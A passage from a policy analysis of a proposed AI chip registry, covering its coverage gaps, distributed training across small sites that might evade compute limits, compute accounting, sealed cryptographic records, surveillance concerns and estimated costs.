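The neglected registry would therefore be only slightly better than the five calls. The calculation uses shares of the world's computing power, and the American shares could differ. It also assumes that small owners' entries are as accurate as everyone else's, which probably makes both registries look better than they would be.

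The remaining clusters would be hard to find from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres big enough for 1,000 H100s, and most of them probably have no AI chips.

Confirming the pause would also be difficult, because chips that are switched off cannot respond to location checks. A cluster shut down as ordered would look the same in the registry as one taken away by lorry. Officials would have to rely on electricity meters and site visits, using the registry to calculate how far each site's power use should fall.

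For the largest clusters, 72 hours may be too long. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at half its peak 8-bit speed could perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the estimated size of GPT-4's training run, in 59 hours. It would make sense for authorities to call those operators first and give them a shorter deadline.

An order to pause would need a legal basis, and companies could ask a court to suspend it within hours. A legislature that wanted the option of a pause would have to write the emergency power in advance as well as fund the registry.

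### What a 5 percent gap could train

Coverage of 95 percent sounds nearly complete. But if the world had 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the other 5 percent would be:

0.05 × 53 million = 2.65 million H100-equivalents

That is slightly more than Epoch AI's projection for the largest training run in late 2027. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. It also depends on how many are in one place. The table uses MIRI's assumption that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed. MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and California's law applies from 10^26.

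| Chips at each site | Number of sites | Time for one site to reach 10^24 | Time for one site to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 million | 1 | 6 minutes | 11 hours |
| 100,000 | about 27 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 265 | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 2,650 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 16 | about 166,000 | 2 years | 200 years |

The site in the first row is unrealistic, since it would use as much power as a large city. Sites with 10,000 chips are also fairly easy to see from space if nobody hides them, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. In a test described by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed all four below that size. With deliberate concealment, they say, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. The most worrying unlisted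 sites would have 1,000 to 10,000 chips, because they could easily escape notice and each could pass MIRI's limit in less than two weeks.

A gap of this size is plausible. Epoch AI's older data link 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million, or 5 percent of the total, untraced.

### Training across many small sites

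The times in the table assume that each site works alone. Newer methods let sites train a model together. Each site trains its own copy for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over the internet. This requires sending far less data than ordinary training does, but some of the work is wasted because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, simulates a well-funded developer that uses many sites, each too small to register under MIRI's draft. The sites have ordinary internet connections and up to two years. The study measures the results like this:

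Equivalent computing = operations performed × efficiency

Quality-adjusted computing = equivalent computing × size factor

Efficiency is a number between 0 and 1 that accounts for the work wasted by training across separate sites. The size factor, also between 0 and 1, accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal.

| Limit that the developer passes | Sites | Cost of hardware | Quality-adjusted computing |
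|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24, MIRI's draft treaty | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25, the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26, California's law | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The study concludes that developers could pass every existing or proposed limit in this way and train models "as capable as current frontier models". Its figures support the first claim better than the second. After spending $3.8 billion, the developer would have a model about as good as one from a normal training run of 2.1 × 10^25 operations, the estimated size of GPT-4's. Because algorithms have improved since GPT-4, a run of that size would now produce a better model, but the developer would still have wasted most of the computing power.

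The highest figures are the least certain. The largest real run of this kind that the study cites used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and California's limit is about 200 times higher. The study bases its main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and it assumes that the developer has enough good training data. The result for MIRI's limit is much more certain because that limit is only about twice the size of the largest real run.

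The study rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against companies and other private groups and moderately effective against governments, with little burden on everyone else. It rates whistleblower programmes as equally effective against private groups but much less so against governments, and internet traffic monitoring as achieving very little. Its argument for a registry is that training scattered across sites needs extra unregistered hardware and costs about three times as much for a run of 10^25 operations.

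That argument is weaker if the registry has a 5 percent gap. With 16 H100s at each site, 34 sites would need 544 chips, and 4,706 sites would need about 75,000. The 2.65 million unlisted H100-equivalents would be enough for 35 runs of the larger size. The high rating therefore depends on the difficulty of one buyer collecting unlisted chips from many scattered owners. A developer that used registered chips would have to spread its purchases among many companies, and accurate beneficial-owner records could link those companies. The developer would also need staff at hundreds or thousands of sites, any of whom might report it.

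The rating also depends on the location checks. According to the study, current chips lack the necessary mechanisms, although Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already provides a rough version of them.

### What the chips are doing, and for whom

Even a complete and accurate registry could not show what a chip was computing or who was renting it from abroad. The same 10,000 chips in Johor might be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and to train a new model for a Shanghai company in the afternoon, without any change to their registry entries. Under the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS still relies on data centres to identify their Chinese customers.

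Cloud providers know much more from their billing records and can also measure power use and network traffic. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work among several providers, unless those providers compared records.

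Software can also try to recognise training from how the chips behave. Ansari reports that such programs identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but under cooperative conditions. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

A registry can support these checks by showing how many chip-hours an operator has to explain. A site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. At half of peak 8-bit speed, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 281,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for at least 439,000 chip-hours, or 61 percent of the total, too few remain for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting" and suggest that inspectors rerun some of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust.

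Ruling out a run becomes much harder when sites can work together. Ten such sites have 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and inspectors would have to account for 96 percent of them to rule out a single shared run. That total would not include unlisted chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a similar point about training methods, which inspectors can check only on monitored chips. Such checks could keep forbidden methods out of the largest data centres, but not out of small secret ones.

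### Whether being listed deters anyone

Supporters of tracking disagree about whether it would prevent violations or mostly help after they had happened. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect tracking to deter violations, although they compare verification to a tax audit, which comes afterwards. Barnett argues that detection deters only if governments also believe that consequences will follow. Leaders may be unwilling to threaten any, in Barnett's view, but those worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be willing to punish others. Koopmanschap and Barten cover only detection and leave the response to later work. There is little direct evidence to settle the question.

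A registry's usefulness depends largely on how long a violation takes. Ten thousand H100s can reach MIRI's limit in 28 hours, so a registry updated every 90 days would normally reveal nothing until the run was over. A two-year run across small sites would continue through about eight updates, any of which might expose it. By forcing violators to use small sites, a registry could give inspectors more time to find them. Scher and Thiergart similarly aim to make violations many times slower or more expensive, for example by increasing training time more than a hundredfold.

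Late discovery is also less useful for AI than for many other offences. Customs officers can seize a smuggled chip, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. According to Barnett, the largest openly available models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and there is no known way to prove that somebody has deleted every copy. The prospect of discovery might still deter a company, which could lose its licences, its chips and a great deal of money, but a government that expected the model to give it a decisive military advantage might accept being caught.

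## Who would hold the records and what that would cost

Both inspectors and saboteurs could use a registry to find a building that holds 10,000 chips, so owners care who holds the records as well as what they contain. A national regulator or an international body could hold them, or manufacturers could keep them and open them on request. Owners could also keep their own entries secret and deposit only a mathematical seal that would expose any later change.

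### Four possible holders

| Holder | Who reads entries in normal times | Who can alter them | If someone hacks the holder | If the holder turns hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | Its staff, and other agencies if the law allows | Companies through new reports; staff through corrections | The whole list leaks, and the hacker may change it | Officials know where to seize chips or whom to pressure |
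| International body | Its staff, and member governments as far as a treaty allows | Each government for its own territory; staff through corrections | Many countries' lists leak together | One member could use the list against another |
| Manufacturers | Each manufacturer, for its own chips | The manufacturer | One brand's records leak | The manufacturer hides sales that would embarrass it |
| Owners, with sealed deposits | Only the owner | Nobody, without breaking the seal | The hacker gets meaningless strings | The holder cannot read the entries, but owners can refuse to open them |

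A national regulator would be the quickest to set up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already has licensing files and can fine companies that don't report. But a regulator's aims change with the government. Kessler, who heads BIS, complained in testimony (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026) that officials had been rubber-stamping licences before the Trump administration. Policy can also change within one administration. In September 2025 BIS extended some controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies, then suspended the change six weeks later. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs that suspension until 10 January 2027. Chip owners who are happy with today's rules still have to consider how later officials might use the addresses they registered.

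An international body might be easier for rival governments to accept, but many more people could read its records. In the system that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, national customs agencies would check shipments against the registration records and seize undeclared chips, so customs officers in every member country would need some access. Ansari mentions a proposal to record chips' serial numbers on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies in many places. If one country rewrote an old entry, its copy would no longer match the others. But sharing full copies would give spies more places to steal the records from, unless the entries were encrypted.

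Manufacturers already have many of the records, and leaving them there would keep the government from browsing them, but it would require trusting the manufacturers. The CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes BIS's November rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A manufacturer that opened its files only after a request would also have time to edit them. Sealing the records in advance would prevent this.

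### How a sealed record works

The best worked-out model comes from nuclear arms control. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten) proposes a way to break a deadlock between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that such a list would show American forces what to bomb if the talks collapsed. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start and reveal it site by site as the talks progressed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had already applied the idea to warheads.

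The seal is a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a very different one. If the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find another file that gives the same string. Depositing the string therefore commits the owner to the file without revealing it.

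For a company with chips at four sites, the process would go like this:

1. The company writes an entry for each site, listing its chips, operator and status.
2. It adds a long secret random number to each entry, along with a random number that the regulator has just published.
3. It hashes each entry with its random numbers, which gives four hashes, h1 to h4.
4. It hashes them in pairs until one is left: top hash = H(H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4)). Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.
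5. It signs the top hash and deposits it with the regulator. The entries stay with the company.
6. If an inspector later asks about site 4, the company reveals that site's entry and random numbers, plus h3 and H(h1, h2). The inspector recalculates the top hash and compares it with the deposit.
7. Each month the company deposits a new top hash, with a signature that also covers the previous deposit. This ties the company to its whole history.

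If the company had changed one serial number in site 4's entry since the deposit, the two top hashes would differ. The inspector would learn nothing about the other three sites. The proof stays short as the list grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of entries the list can hold. A list of 50 million entries would need a proof of 26 hashes, or 832 bytes.

The secret random number prevents guessing. Suppose an entry said only which of 30,000 data centres held a company's chips. Without the secret number, a spy could hash all 30,000 possibilities and look for a match. The regulator's number shows that the company made the commitment after the regulator published that number, and the deposit date is the latest the company could have made it.

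Entries can also have layers. Philippe and colleagues put a missile site's type, coordinates and status in an outer layer, along with a hash of an inner layer, which lists the numbers of warheads and missiles. A chip owner could reveal a site's address and operator in an emergency but keep the chip count sealed until an inspection.

To deal with omissions, the scheme covers the map of North Korea with 151,200 points about a mile apart, and each point has its own place in the tree even if nothing is there. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it would name the point, and North Korea could prove whether its list had a site there. If the list had none, a special inspection would follow. A chip registry could arrange the tree by chip identity instead, so that an owner would have to show whether it had declared a chip that an inspector had found. There are far too many possible identities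 to store a place for each, but Philippe and colleagues point to other data structures that don't require it.

### What a seal cannot do

A seal preserves whatever the owner wrote, even if it is false. A company could declare 8,000 chips at a site that had 10,000, and every later check of the hashes would succeed. Only an inspection would find the other 2,000. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections for the same reason, and note that the United States would gain more confidence if it could choose the sites at random. Early inspections would be the most useful, because the owner cannot rewrite an entry once an inspector has confirmed it.

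An owner can also lose the file or refuse to open it, and nobody can rebuild it from its hash. A law would have to punish refusal severely, or make owners deposit an encrypted copy, with the key split among several trustees. Trustees who colluded could then read everything. Cryptographers have designed escrow systems that limit this danger by requiring so much computing to open each record that a hostile authority could open a few but not all.

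Sealed entries are also hard to search. Officials could not use them to find ten small companies with the same beneficial owner. They could still match the two sides of a sale if the buyer and seller agreed on a secret number and each deposited a hash of that number and the same sale details. A chip owner could also prove that its sealed entries added up to fewer than 10,000 chips by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The proof would cover only the chips the owner had declared. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "Warhead Passport" that combines such proofs with commitments.

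Hash functions sometimes become less secure as researchers find new attacks. Finding two files with the same 256-bit hash by trial and error takes about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible, but researchers found a shortcut for an older function, SHA-1, and made two different PDFs with the same hash. An owner who could do that could deposit one hash and later choose which of two files to reveal. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions, so that the commitment stays secure if any one of them is sound, and making new commitments if doubts arise.

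Companies or countries could start using seals without a treaty. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how a country could limit its missiles on its own and periodically show that some silos are empty. A public random number generator would help choose the silos, and satellites would check them. Satellites can't count chips inside a building, but a cloud company could use public random numbers to choose which of its sites an auditor inspects.

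A mixture is probably best for a standby registry. The regulator would need access to chip identities and models, and to the emergency contacts for large sites, because it could not wait for hundreds of owners to open their files during a 72-hour pause. Exact chip lists for each site could stay sealed until an inspection.

### Spies, saboteurs and competitors

Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's records of who uses large amounts of computing power would be a "uniquely attractive target" for commercial and state espionage. An employee who left the regulator for a competing firm would take knowledge of the records with them, so a spy might not need to hack the regulator. Cloud companies publish little about the location, size or operation of their large data centres.

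Epoch AI's public database already lists many of the largest sites, so a saboteur looking for a huge data centre doesn't need the registry. Outsiders would learn more from the registry's entries on storerooms, military sites and medium-sized clusters, so those are the most worth sealing.

Commercial plans are harder to protect. If a company registered 100,000 chips at a new site, a competitor who saw the entry would learn about its expansion months before it released a model. Sastry and colleagues note that leading AI companies increasingly keep their use of computing power secret, partly so that rivals cannot work out the cost of catching up. Supporters of the Chip Security Act answer that chipmakers already see more sensitive information. The CAIS Action Fund says that operators track each GPU's power use, which could reveal training schedules, and that Nvidia promotes such monitoring to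 its customers. That is a good argument about how sensitive the data are, but companies would have no choice about which regulator received them, as they usually do with suppliers.

Secrecy between governments also carries risks. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for the United States to build more. If two governments each overestimate how many chips the other has, exchanging some records could be safer for both than exchanging none.

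### The burden on small owners

Over five years, a university with 16 chips might file one purchase report, five yearly confirmations and one disposal report. BIS estimates that its standard application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. At that rate, the seven reports would take about three and a half hours, for hardware that might have cost $640,000. Fear of being fined for a missed report could be a greater burden than the paperwork.

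Sastry and colleagues would leave small-scale computing out of any controls. They also describe the objection that even a high threshold will cover much of the industry as companies use more computing power. If small owners had to report only when they sell or scrap chips, they would avoid most of the paperwork and still be in the registry.

### Surveillance and remote shutdown

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which criticised the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, fears that location checks would give attackers a way into the chips. American military systems, hospitals and power networks use the same chip models, so one flaw might expose the locations of all these chips or let an attacker switch them off. The group also objects that the Senate's version would require a study of ways to modify the functions of smuggled chips, which the group sees as a step towards a kill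 switch.

The group compares the plan to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to listen in. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the next year, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch or a later Congress from requiring one. According to CSIS, the 2025 bill would have let officials mandate further mechanisms within two years if a study supported them.

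The comparison with Clipper is less convincing for a registry than for some of the other proposals. Clipper was meant to let the government read private messages. A registry needs only each chip's public key, which can be used to verify a signature but not to read data or control the chip. It could also work through company reports and inspections, without any new software. Location checks add more risk because the chip must respond to outside messages, though the CAIS Action Fund argues that the checks would use attestation features the chips already have.

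Supporters also say that location data would stay with companies, which would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That answer applies to records held by manufacturers but not to a regulator's registry, which is meant to give the government the location before anything has gone wrong. Owners worried about surveillance therefore have a stronger case against a government registry than against the bill. Sealing the site entries would meet much of that concern, as would a law that limited who could open them and required a record of every search.

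### Buyers who go elsewhere

Foreign customers may not want chips that send information to the US government. CSIS compares the problem to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in Europe and Israel could gain by presenting themselves as neutral. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law expects some countries to turn to Chinese suppliers.

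In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip, citing claims by American experts that the chips could reveal their location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoor. The episode shows that tracking proposals can easily damage trust, but also that a government can make this accusation even without a tracking law.

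The CAIS Action Fund argues that tracking would increase exports. In its view, if the United States cannot tell where chips go, it has to block sales to whole regions or accept smuggling, and blocked buyers will look elsewhere. The November 2026 rule, which BIS justified by the risk of diversion, supports part of this argument. A buyer in Malaysia might now prefer registration to waiting for a licence. But registration would help that buyer only if BIS relaxed the licence requirement for registered chips, which the Chip Security Act doesn't oblige it to do.

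Buyers also have few alternatives for now, since Huawei's output is still small. That could change while a registry is in use, so its designers should avoid features that scare off customers and add little. A paper record with occasional inspections would probably lose fewer sales than compulsory software. CSIS also recommends voluntary checks that give trustworthy buyers easier access, which could give foreign owners a reason to register.

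### What it would cost

A full registry would need far more staff than the pilot that Fist and Grunewald priced at under $1 million. BIS's budget gives a rough idea of what staff cost. The bureau has requested $450 million and 1,077 posts for fiscal year 2027, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, or about $418,000 per post including overheads. New enforcement staff cost more. Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports a request of nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists:

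$152 million ÷ 313 ≈ $485,000 per post

The number of reports depends on how many chips travel together. Companies sold about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, by the earlier estimate, or about 13 million chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip. We assume these chips move in batches of 500, and that each batch is sold twice before installation. Each sale needs one report from the buyer and one from the seller, and the installation needs one more. We also assume that 2,000 sites send a weekly file of repairs and scrapped chips.

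Batches: 13 million ÷ 500 = 26,000

Reports on new chips: 26,000 × 5 = 130,000

Weekly files: 2,000 × 52 = 104,000

Total: 234,000 reports a year

The table assumes that 19 percent of the 52,000 sales go unmatched, the share found in the early audit of the radioactive-source system, and that each mismatch takes four hours to resolve. It uses the higher cost per post and 1,800 working hours a year.

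| Task | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve unmatched sales | 52,000 × 0.19 × 4 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 22 posts | $10.7 million |
| Inspect 500 sites | 500 × 2 people × 1 week ÷ 45 weeks ≈ 22 posts | $10.7 million |
| Run the software and security, search ownership records and help owners file | 56 posts, a guess | $27.2 million |
| Companies' time for filing | 234,000 × 29.7 minutes, at $100 an hour | $11.6 million |
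| Total | | About $60 million |

Spread over the year's new chips:

$60 million ÷ 13 million ≈ $4.60 per chip

The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, which implies a price of about $36,000 to $50,000 each. At $40,000 per chip, the registry would add about 0.01 percent to the price, and its yearly cost would equal the price of 1,500 chips. Building the system and adding old chips might cost about as much as running it for the first year.

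Batch size is the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. If chips moved in batches of 50, the registry would need about 200 more people to resolve mismatches, and the total would rise to about $214 million a year, still only $16 per chip. These figures leave out the cost of location checks and the cost to owners of keeping inventories, which large operators already keep for their own purposes.

The government's share would be a much larger sum for BIS than for the chip industry. At about $49 million, it would be a fifth of the bureau's $235 million budget for fiscal year 2026 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). Hiring could be slow, too. GAO found that BIS grew from 403 funded posts to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and had no long-term plan for its workforce. The 100 posts in this estimate equal more than half the number it added in that time.

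Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines. A standby registry could not count on fines for funding, because it would have few violations to punish. A $5 fee on each new chip would raise $65 million a year, enough to cover the government's costs if sales stayed near their 2026 level.
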